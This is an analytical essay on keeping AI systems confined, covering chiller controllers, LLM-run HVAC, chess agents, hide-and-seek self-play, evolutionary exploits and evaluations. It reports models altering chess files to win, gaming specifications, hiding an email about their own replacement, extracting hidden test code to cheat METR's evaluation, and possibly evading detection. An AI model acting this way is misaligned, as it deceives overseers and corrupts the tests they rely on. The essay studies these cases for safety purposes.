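As with the sluice gate, a short list of options does not make the choice safe. Running no chillers is sensible in winter, when cold outdoor air can cool the water. But in a heatwave it would leave the building without cooling, so the temperature limits have to rule it out then.

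The real controllers offer a weaker guarantee than the illustrative plant. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that every recommended setting obeyed the constraints on settings, but not that temperatures and other readings would stay within their limits, because that depended on the networks' predictions and on the weather. In the test for which they report details, the AI kept within those limits most of the time, about as often as the fixed rules did. Some small violations were acceptable, and larger ones returned control to the fixed rules.

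Writing down the limits was also difficult. Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never needed a complete list of what was unacceptable. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, so no setting satisfied them all. Conflicts are easy to notice because the controller stops producing settings, but when a limit is missing, everything appears to work until the plant enters a condition that someone should have ruled out.

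### Why the plant stays closed

Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report a case in which the AI acted on anything except its settings. Even so, one of Google's operators was amazed that it had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. In Taylor's terms this was exploratory novelty, because a colder water temperature was already among the options and the system had found a better use of a control that people understood.

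The best reason to trust the limits is that engineers know roughly how much heat a chiller can remove and how fast a large volume of water can warm up. They do not need an exact model of the plant for this. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, and the plants changed during the project as equipment wore and sensors drifted.

However, the limits apply to sensor readings, which can be wrong. In one plant, the main water supply had a limit of 45°F, and a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. This was correct if the main sensor was accurate, but if it had been reading 2°F too low, the water would have been too warm even though every reading was within its limit. A machine may also have physical effects that no sensor measures, as happened with evolved circuits.

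Google's AI runs in the cloud and constantly exchanges data with the data centres, so the system is far from isolated. This matters less than one might expect, because the connection carries sensor readings in one direction and settings in the other, and the AI has no task that involves using the network for anything else. The AI also can't output language. It can output only twelve numbers, each with its own range, which leaves it very little room to persuade an operator of anything.

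No other AI system is learning to respond to the controller either. People do respond to it, as the engineers did when they relaxed the limits. After each such change, someone has to recheck the reasoning about safe conditions.

The controller also has no information about anything beyond the plant. Its networks take 62 numbers as input, produce 25 predictions, and are trained only on the plant's own records. It chooses one combination of settings at a time, using predictions that reach 15 minutes ahead. An agent that understood operators might find that persuading them to loosen a limit would save more energy, but this controller's data gives it no way to represent that idea.

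### A general-purpose model at the same controls

If a large language model ran the same plant, a program that rejects a water temperature of 60°F would still reject it. The network connection could also stay narrow if the model ran on a computer at the site. But the model would know about people, software and the internet, and it would usually read and write text. The limits on the plant's temperatures could therefore still hold while the limits on the AI's other effects failed.

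*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) tested a general-purpose model in a real office in Yokohama with seven air-conditioning units and about 19 workers. The model received sensor data, a description of where people were sitting and their comments on comfort. It proposed temperature settings, which the occupants could apply with the thermostats. The best results were a 47.92% reduction in electricity use and a 26.36% improvement in comfort, compared with ordinary operation.

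A preliminary test with hypothetical rooms showed how language could give a model options beyond air-conditioning settings. When the researchers asked GPT-4 only for settings, it gave inconsistent values. They then asked it to advise office workers as well, and told it that someone in Room 1 rated their comfort as 5 out of 10. GPT-4 gave settings and also recommended that the person move to Room 3, which was warmer. The advice was harmless and the researchers had asked for advice, but the model could now try to change where people sat, and limits on water temperature or air flow wouldn't prevent that.

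*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published up to March 2026. None reported sustained operational use, and 12 of the 15 studies of control used only simulation. The review concludes that instructions in a prompt cannot by themselves enforce limits on comfort, settings or equipment. It recommends that language models propose settings for a physics-based model to approve, which would keep the separation that Google and Trane used.

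*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a later trial in which language models directly changed the settings of a working test plant in South Korea. The plant supplies very dry air of the kind some factories need. Every command from the model went through a fixed program, which checked whether the setting was on the permitted list, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed something. The program also limited the size of each change and the total change per hour. The models brought the controlled quantity into its target range in 12 of 14 live runs. This is encouraging evidence that a general-purpose model can do useful work through a narrow channel, but fourteen runs provide little evidence about rare failures, and reaching a target does not show whether a model would look for another channel.

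People can also change the plant's settings through supervisory software or through a web page on a server beside the plant, and the same server hosts the language-model assistant. One of the real incidents that Joo and Kim had their models diagnose from the plant's records was a series of setting changes that came from outside the assistant's server. The safety program limits a model only if the model cannot use these other routes. Google's controller could not have used a web page even if someone had connected it to one, but a language model with general software tools might. Engineers who replace a specialised controller with a general-purpose model therefore need to secure routes that they could previously ignore.

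Commercial products are moving towards broader roles. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports that Honeywell is piloting AI agents at six sites, including a hotel in Dubai and a shopping mall in Singapore. The agents can coordinate actions across a building's systems. Operators can choose manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous control and can override the agents at any time. The agents also sort alarms and help operators decide which need attention. If an agent wrongly gave a low priority to an alarm about its own actions, operators could still override the agent but might not know they needed to.

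## Chess as a set of rules and chess as a program on a computer

A program that plays chess or Go can train against itself, a method known as self-play, so that its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does. The controller of a cooling plant has no opponent that learns to beat it. Self-play shows how much novelty a capable agent can produce when the legal moves and the possible results never change.

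### Learning from games against itself

DeepMind trained AlphaGo first on games between people and then through self-play, and AlphaGo beat top human players at Go. A later program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and random play and reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these numbers to look ahead, concentrating on the moves that seem promising, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero plays the move selected by the search, then chooses for the other side in the same way. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its estimates of who will win are closer to the actual result. The next search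 starts from these improved outputs, and the cycle continues for millions of games.

Each improvement also strengthens the opponent. A trap that wins games stops working once the network learns to avoid it, so the network has to find something else. The developers don't have to supply strategies and cannot predict which ones will appear. But the process never adds new legal moves or new kinds of result.

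Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo as their first example of an open-ended system. The artifacts, in their sense, are the successive versions of the program during training. These versions are novel because they win with moves that professionals would be unlikely to play, and learnable because people who study AlphaGo's play do better against it. But training keeps producing versions that can beat someone who has learned from the earlier ones.

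Hughes and colleagues describe the result as narrow superhuman intelligence. Self-play at Go cannot by itself lead to a scientific discovery that combines ideas from several fields, or to actions other than Go moves. They argue that the rules make the search for new strategies manageable, and that people can learn from the results largely because people invented the game. This narrowness is an advantage for someone who wants a closed environment, because AlphaGo can surprise any Go player only through its choice of where to place a stone.

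### Why an isolated system must repeat itself

There is also a mathematical limit on what can happen under fixed rules. Suppose a system has $N$ possible states, nothing outside affects it, and each state completely determines the next:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t).$$

There are only $N$ possible states, so at least two of the first $N+1$ states, $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_N$, must be the same, which means $s_i=s_j$ for some $i<j$. The same state always leads to the same successor, so $s_{i+1}=s_{j+1}$, and the system repeats the same loop forever, reaching no new state after $N$ steps.

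A system with only finitely many possible artifacts cannot be open-ended forever under Hughes and colleagues' definition. The definition requires the error of a fixed prediction to keep rising, but that error can take only finitely many values.

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, asked how part of a finite system could escape this limit. They illustrate the answer with six numbered states. Under one fixed rule, the system must start repeating within six steps. If something outside can switch it between two rules, it may go through

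$$3, 5, 6, 6, 4, 1, 2$$

before settling into a loop of 5, 6, 4, 1. Here state 6 leads first to 6 and then to 4, which is impossible under a single fixed rule.

They then tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. A row of $w$ cells has $2^w$ states and, if isolated, must repeat a state within that many steps.

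Adams and colleagues called one row the "organism" and let a second row, the "environment", influence which rule the organism followed. A run counted as open-ended if the organism went more than $2^w$ steps without repeating and took a path that none of the 256 rules could produce alone.

In the version they considered most interesting, the organism's next rule depended on its current rule, its own state and the environment. With seven cells in each row, about 1.1% of the sampled runs were open-ended. The figure rose to 5.3% when the environment was about two and a half times as wide as the organism. When the environment was half as wide, they found no open-ended runs for any organism size they tested. When the rule changed at random instead, only about one run in 200,000 was open-ended for a seven-cell organism.

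The organism escapes only its own limit, because organism and environment together still form a finite, isolated system. With seven cells in each row and eight bits to record the organism's current rule, the combined system has

$$2^{7+7+8} = 2^{22} \approx 4.2 \text{ million}$$

states, compared with 128 for the organism alone. These automata are far too simple for the percentages to tell us anything about AI systems. But the reasoning supports the first step of the withholding argument, that new options come from sources outside the agent. The limit on an isolated agent depends on the agent, whereas the limit on a connected agent depends on everything it is connected to, and for an agent on the internet that is much of the world.

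Self-play has a similar structure. To the learner, the opponent is a changing environment, which helps explain how fixed rules can produce new strategies for so long. But the learner, the opponent and the board all run on the same computer. If that computer is isolated and generates its random numbers with a program, the whole system must eventually repeat.

### Finite but too large to list

"Eventually" can be a very long time. One way to see how large chess is, without considering which positions are legal, is to count the ways of placing all thirty-two pieces on the board:

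$$\frac{64!}{32!\,(8!)^2\,(2!)^6} \approx 4.6\times10^{42}.$$

The denominator removes duplicates, since swapping two empty squares, two white pawns or two black knights changes nothing. The count is only a rough estimate, because it includes some impossible positions, such as those with pawns on the back row, and leaves out every position that follows a capture. A computer that listed a billion billion of these arrangements every second would take about ten million times the age of the universe to finish.

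A program that learns to play chess has many more states than the board. A neural network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, is small by current standards, yet it has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, a number with more than nine million digits. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the time before a real system must repeat could exceed the age of the universe, so nobody could observe the repetition.

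A finite option space can therefore still be too large to list in practice. Nobody can read through all the strategies AlphaZero might adopt and mark the worrying ones. Chess is safe because its rules limit the effects that play can have, and establishing that limit doesn't require a list of strategies. As with the cooling plant, the limit holds for every sequence of moves and every player, however strong, provided that something enforces the rules.

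### Palisade's chess experiment

The rules of chess define which moves are part of the game. When chess runs on a computer, the position is data in memory or in a file, and the rules are instructions in a program. An agent that can access the data may be able to change the position in ways the rules of chess don't allow.

In early 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, tested what language models would do in this situation. The researchers told each model to win against Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than people or any of the models tested. The models played Black and entered their moves through a shell, a text interface for giving commands to a computer (Morris, 2025, *Sore loser*). The models could also write down their reasoning before each move, where the researchers could read it.

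TIME reported that the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by means other than playing chess in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers gave them hints, while OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini did not try. In one game that o1-preview was losing, it wrote that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It then altered the game's files, and Stockfish resigned.

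The rules of chess did not limit what these models could do. A shell accepts any command, and commands can be combined into programs, which is the kind of free combination Zhu and Van Roy found in their open-ended example. The researchers who tested these models had not tried to close the environment, because they wanted to see what the models would do with this access.

Critics have questioned what the percentages measure. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and read too much into what they saw. They object that the chess study counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse the engine, although such moves could simply be bad ones. They accept the claim for a newer OpenAI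 model, o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, compared with 8% for R1.

*Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on Chess.com, reports that cheating became more common when the researchers described Stockfish as "powerful". Summerfield and colleagues note that it was especially common when the models learned that they could not win by normal play. At that point, a model that took the instruction to win literally could only cheat. We can therefore learn little from this test about how often models would cheat in ordinary work.

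Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME to treat the figures as approximate because developers can change a model without telling its users. In preliminary tests o1-preview had hacked more often, but the researchers left those results out after the rate fell, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. The researchers also cautioned that R1 may have done worse than it could have, because heavy demand made DeepSeek's service unstable and left the model less time to reason.

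These are good reasons to distrust the rates and to be careful about saying that a model schemed. They matter less for deciding whether the environment was closed, because a single game won by altering the files shows that it was open, whatever the model was trying to do.

### Newer models and other tasks

Palisade's researchers suspected that reinforcement learning was partly responsible, because it rewards models for persisting until they solve a hard problem. Later work supports this suspicion. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) regarded the chess test as a single toy setting and built eight others to study specification gaming, which means scoring well by doing something the designers did not intend. They compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was the first with further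 training in reasoning, and it gamed the task 32% to 170% more often. Telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the setting reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it.

One of their settings needs no command line. A model sorts a user's emails and can label each one only "read" or "ignore". One email recommends replacing the user's email assistant, which is the model itself. The researchers measured whether the model hid this email more often than a similar one about a different assistant. As with the one-bit oracle, limiting the model to two answers doesn't determine which one it will give. Chess on paper avoids this problem because its rules define the goal, so any sequence of legal moves that ends in checkmate is a real win, even if nobody expected it.

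Little evidence exists on how 2026 models behave when playing chess. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, published in September 2026, describes 20 runs with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. In three of the ten ordinary runs, the model used its opponent's chess engine to choose its own moves. The other ten runs began with a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that did not mention engines. In those runs, the model never used the engine and lost every game. Even if the agreement had no effect, all three cases would fall in the ordinary group by chance about one time in ten. The pilot therefore shows that a current model sometimes uses its opponent's engine, but not that an agreement prevents this.

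Something similar happened with StarCraft, a real-time strategy game. DeepMind's AlphaStar had earlier learned through self-play to rival top professionals at StarCraft II. It had to improve by playing because it had no way to fetch someone else's program. Lane (2026) reports in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* that GPT-6 Astra instead tried to gain an advantage by taking a bot that a person had written.

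A model that behaves well in games may not behave well elsewhere. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) describes CheatBench, a set of tests in which the Center for AI Safety deliberately left shortcuts to ready-made answers. The rate at which models took them ranged from 48.2% for Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of some game tasks but in 100% of some knowledge-work tasks, such as writing reports. Because the testers planted the shortcuts and the instructions did not expressly forbid them, these figures do not measure how often models cheat in normal use. They do suggest that a model's good behavior at chess does not justify leaving files open to it in another job.

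### The same game with a referee

Language models can also play chess without a command line. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which leading models, as of February 2026, play one another. On each turn a model receives the position and the list of earlier moves as text, and must reply with one move in standard notation. It has no tools. A separate program keeps the board and checks whether the move is legal. If the move is illegal, the program reports this without giving a reason, and the model may try again. After four failed attempts, the model loses the game.

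In this setting a model can propose an illegal move, and weaker models often did so late in the game, but the proposal does not change the board. At worst, an illegal move loses the game for the player who made it. *LLM CHESS* (2025) uses a similar arrangement with three permitted actions: see the board, see the legal moves, and make a move.

o3 played in both settings, which allows a fairly direct comparison. In Palisade's set-up, it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games. In Game Arena, where it had no file to rewrite, it had the third-highest chess rating. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the instructions differed and o3's opponents in Game Arena were other language models, which it had a chance of beating fairly. A model facing Stockfish through Game Arena's interface would have more reason to look for another way to win, but it would still have to send its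 answer to a program that accepts only legal moves.

The rules of chess were the same in both settings, but in one the agent could write directly to where the computer stored the position, and in the other it could only send requests to a program that did the writing. AlphaZero also could change the position only by making a legal move, so its years of human-equivalent practice went into chess. The surrounding software has to confine an agent to chess, for every output the agent can produce, because telling it to play chess is not enough.

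Confinement weakens a model's play. Many of the models tested for *LLM CHESS* performed poorly even against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Someone who only wanted good moves would connect the model to a chess engine, which is the sort of tool that the argument for withholding would rule out. The lost strength matters a great deal when people use an agent to get things done, though not when they are testing the model's own ability.

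The referee is also software, and it has to interpret whatever text the model sends. An error in that program could let a message do more than name a move, just as an error in a proof checker can cause it to accept a false theorem. Game Arena also records the models' reasoning for people to study, so that reasoning leaves the system along with the moves.

Some games also make free conversation part of the rules. Game Arena includes Werewolf, in which eight players talk, accuse one another and vote, while two of them secretly work against the rest. The game's program enforces the votes and controls who sees each message, and the game can only end with one side winning. But nobody could list everything the players might say, and the rules allow players to deceive one another.

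## Hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with exploitable physics

A referee program can confine a chess player because every move is either legal or illegal. A simulated physical world has no list of legal moves. Its physics engine, the program that calculates how objects move and collide, allows whatever follows from its code, including results nobody expected.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with exploitable physics. The yard contained a few boxes and ramps, which the agents used in ways the researchers had not foreseen.

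### The yard and its rules

Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps, with walls and rooms in random places. Each agent was a simulated sphere that could move, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents could see objects and other agents within a 135-degree cone if nothing blocked the view.

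A game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned 1 at each step when no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 when a seeker could see at least one. The seekers' reward was the opposite. An agent that went too far outside the 18-metre-square play area lost 10. Agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

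The environment looks small, with three kinds of action and at most eleven movable objects. The agents learned through self-play, as AlphaZero did. Bowen Baker told Inverse that about 4,000 games ran in parallel and that nearly 500 million took place within five days.

### Six strategies

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to make a fort by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. After only about 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the yard and lock them there before building the fort.

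Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end there, because the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began bringing a box to one of the locked ramps. A seeker climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box, grabbed it and rode it to the fort. The researchers called this box surfing. The hiders then learned to lock every unused box before they built their shelter.

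Forts and ramps worked much as the designers had intended. Box surfing relied on a flaw in their rule for agents' movement, not in the physics engine. The rule let an agent move by applying a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. The designers hadn't worked out the consequence, which was that an agent on top of a box could hold the box and push both of them along.

Other tricks used errors in the physics engine. Hiders learned to push ramps out through the yard's outer walls at certain angles, according to Inverse. Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, Packt Hub reported. In rare cases, hiders also took a box and kept running away from the game area, until the researchers added the penalty for leaving.

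Someone who had watched the first 300 million games could have described every strategy the agents had used and still not have known about surfing. In a smaller experiment, they would have seen even fewer strategies. Agents updated from smaller batches of experience never learned to defend against ramps.

An agent can also surprise its designers without any flaw in the movement rules or the engine. In one variant, hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers tried different penalties for approaching the walls, but the hiders kept using small variations of the same strategy.

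### How an opponent supplies new problems

The yard's code did not change during training, but each team's problem did. Let $u(h,s)$ be the hiders' average reward when they use strategy $h$ and the seekers use strategy $s$. Leaving aside the penalty for going out of bounds, the seekers' reward is $-u(h,s)$. In a simplified version of training, the teams take turns finding the best reply to each other:

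$$h_{t+1} = \arg\max_h u(h,s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \arg\min_s u(h_{t+1},s).$$

The function $u$ stays the same throughout training, but the hiders are trying to maximise $u(h,s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the seekers' current strategy, so the best choice can change whenever $s_t$ does. A fort is an excellent hiding place only until the seekers can use ramps. Real training makes many small adjustments instead of jumping to the best reply, but the effect is similar.

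Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call such a self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. They illustrate the idea with one-player Go, in which the aim is to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to place stones all round the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who also places stones produces a game that has occupied people for millennia.

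Leibo and colleagues hypothesize that social interaction is a source of innovation, because one agent's solution creates a problem for another. They apply this to cooperation as well as competition. For example, a group that stops its members from overusing a shared pasture then has to decide who will enforce the limit. They draw their examples from biology, human societies and games.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the yard without the contest, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. These agents moved boxes readily only when the researchers set the algorithm to count box positions alone. They moved the boxes much less when it counted everything they could observe. So the contest led to purposeful use of the objects, while a direct reward for novelty mostly did not. This is some evidence for withholding other agents from an environment that people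 want to keep predictable.

Such sequences can also stop producing new strategies. If there are finitely many strategies and ties always break the same way, the simplified version must eventually repeat itself, as an isolated system does. The teams may settle on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither team can improve on alone, or they may cycle, as when rock leads to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors back to rock.

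Forgetting can produce the same circle in larger games, since an old trick works again once the opponent has forgotten how to defend against it. Developers therefore often train an agent against many of its earlier versions. Leibo and colleagues suggest that human culture avoids such circles because it preserves knowledge for an exceptionally long time.

Baker and colleagues thought the agents were unlikely to go beyond the six strategies. How many emerged depended on how varied the yard was. With random walls, even one agent per team and seven boxes of fixed shape produced all six. Without walls, the researchers saw four strategies or two, depending on what else they varied. Making a simulator more uniform can therefore reduce surprising behavior, but the agents also learn fewer skills.

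### Exploits without an opponent

Removing the opponent takes away a source of new problems but leaves the simulator's flaws. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which evolutionary algorithms exploited such flaws. These algorithms score a set of candidate designs, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected the task to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that its value became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, though the same controller would have been disastrous on a real ship.

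Another simulator, used to develop soft robots, saved computing time by taking larger time steps for bodies made of fewer cells. The algorithm produced tiny robots that sank into the ground between steps. The engine then pushed them back out, and the energy this added moved them along.

A third algorithm, GenProg, repairs faulty computer programs. In one experiment, it scored candidate programs by comparing their output with the correct output stored in files. One candidate deleted those files. Because of how the test worked, every candidate then received a perfect score.

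Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur. The anecdotes do show that repeatedly selecting for a high score is enough to produce exploits, even when the agent has no opponent and no understanding of the simulator.

### Can an algorithm find a new use for a box?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that algorithms cannot find new uses for things. Their argument is based on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment offers to an agent with particular goals. An engine block, for example, can drive a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight or crack open a coconut. They hold that nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce one use from another.

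They argue that an algorithm works deductively from a predefined set of objects, properties and relations. It can combine these in an enormous number of ways, but it cannot find a property that the set did not contain, at least implicitly. They conclude that "algorithms cannot jury-rig", and add that only living things, which build and maintain themselves, have goals of their own. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, repeats that artificial "agents" are not proper agents.

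Box surfing seems to count against this claim. It looks very much like jury-rigging, because the agents used a box that the designers had provided for building as a vehicle. If the claim were right, it would seem to be good news for closed environments, because an AI in a simulator could never go beyond what the simulator's premises contain.

Roli and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They reply that a machine's behaviour may surprise people and still follow from its program. They say the same of digital evolution, which in their view has never gone beyond what was implicit in a simulation's premises. Surfing did follow from the yard's code. But "implicit" in this sense covers everything the code allows, including errors that nobody knows about. Feldt's overflow was also implicit in his simulator, and he could not have listed it in advance.

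Roli and colleagues can maintain their view against these results only by denying that a use is new if the rules of the world already entailed it. That seems to exclude their own example of cracking a coconut on an engine block, because the result is also entailed by the block being hard and sharp and the coconut being breakable. They could answer that the real world, unlike a simulator, has no complete set of properties from which to deduce anything. That may be a real difference, but it doesn't make the agent in the simulator any less able to surprise its designers.

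Their argument about robots is easier to test. They say a robot that has to combine several steps before the coconut cracks cannot tell whether it is making progress, so it can succeed only by luck, after an unknown amount of time. Box surfing also took several steps in the right order, with no reward for the individual steps. The seekers needed roughly 250 million more games after the ramp defence appeared, so luck and repetition probably played a large part. But training then turned a lucky success into a strategy the agents could repeat.

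Roli and colleagues are right that the seekers did not choose their goal, since the researchers supplied it. But this matters little to someone trying to limit the seekers' options, because an agent that only recombines existing parts can still do things that people have not imagined.

### Language models that exploit their tests

Language models now find flaws in software tests, much as the seekers found flaws in the yard's physics. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits such a flaw to earn reward during training. Models can also exploit flaws in tests they first encounter after training.

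On 26 June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating in Sol more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software.

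The estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, the usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The middle interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared.

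METR points out that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate METR measured may not hold elsewhere. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

The hide-and-seek agents started with no knowledge and needed hundreds of millions of games to find surfing. A language model already knows a lot about how people build and test software, so it can look for a weakness in a test it has never seen. METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

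### Whether repair ever finishes

Designers can fix an exploit once they know about it. Lehman and colleagues report many successful repairs, including all those that GenProg's users needed. Any given program has a finite number of flaws, so repair would eventually finish if each fix removed one flaw and added none.

However, fixes sometimes create new opportunities for exploits. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jumped, and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity. Some grew into tall towers. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and the algorithm produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They fell head first and swung the foot into the air, earning nearly ten times the previous score without jumping. In another project, physicists corrected a model of carbon that had allowed every atom to occupy the same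 point. The algorithm then found a second violation of physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

It is also hard to know when the last flaw has gone. Suppose an agent exploits a flaw in a fraction $p$ of its runs. The probability of seeing no exploit in $n$ runs is

$$(1-p)^n,$$

which is about 5% when $p = 3/n$. After 300 clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Even this assumes that the agent stays the same. In the yard, box surfing was absent or very rare for hundreds of millions of games before training made it a regular strategy.

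Charles Ofria's experiment suggests that repairs last longest when they limit the unwanted effect, as the engineers did with the cooling plant's temperature, and don't depend on recognising each trick. Ofria wanted to prevent self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He first tested each mutant separately and deleted any that was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves when given the test's fixed inputs, so they passed. When he varied the inputs, they performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, and enough of them still passed. He succeeded when he tracked copying rates in the main environment and removed any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

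METR has a related worry about language models. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to evade detection. Fixing every exploit that testers notice could leave unnoticed exploits in place.

### When a false score matters

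The hide-and-seek exploits were not dangerous, because they could change the agents' scores but nothing outside the simulator. The agents' outputs moved simulated spheres, and when a ramp passed through a wall, both the ramp and the wall were simulated.

The reply is weaker when the test runs on parts of a real computer. GenProg's candidate program deleted real files, though they mattered only to the experiment. Sol's exploits also acted on the software around its tasks. Whether such an exploit stays harmless depends on what else that computer can reach.

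People also use scores to make decisions. If Feldt had trusted his simulator, he might have recommended a controller that would have destroyed aircraft. METR used its evaluation of Sol to help judge whether the model could fully automate AI research, a question that bears on which safeguards OpenAI's own rules require. METR's testers noticed the cheating and looked for other evidence.

Habits learned in training can also persist outside the simulator. This was not much of a concern with the hide-and-seek agents. When Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five other tasks with the same kinds of objects, they did better than agents trained from scratch on some tasks but not on others, and the differences were small. The concern is greater for language models, because developers train a model in artificial environments and then give the same model real work.

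## Evolved circuits that used physics their designers had ignored

All the exploits in the simulated yard followed from the simulator's code, which the researchers could read. No equivalent code exists for a physical machine. Engineers describe a chip by what its parts should do and leave out most of the physics, because they rarely need it. In two experiments, evolutionary algorithms wired up real electronic parts, and some of the resulting circuits worked only because of physics that such descriptions omit.

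### A circuit that needed disconnected cells

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a 100-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. Each cell could perform a simple logical operation and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set every operation and connection. No string could damage the chip, so the evolutionary algorithm was free to try any of them. It therefore had $2^{1800}$ possible actions, or about $10^{542}$.

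The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Each of the chip's cells reacts in a few billionths of a second, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

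The algorithm started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it the two tones in ten half-second bursts, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between them. The best string survived unchanged, and the algorithm bred 49 others from the better performers, with an average of about three random changes in each. Thompson ran 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time.

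Partway through, the circuit produced waveforms that Thompson said would seem absurd to a digital designer. The transistors in a digital chip amplify so strongly that their outputs usually settle at one of two voltages, which stand for 0 and 1. Designers follow rules that keep this description accurate, but Thompson imposed none, so the algorithm kept any transistor behaviour that raised the score.

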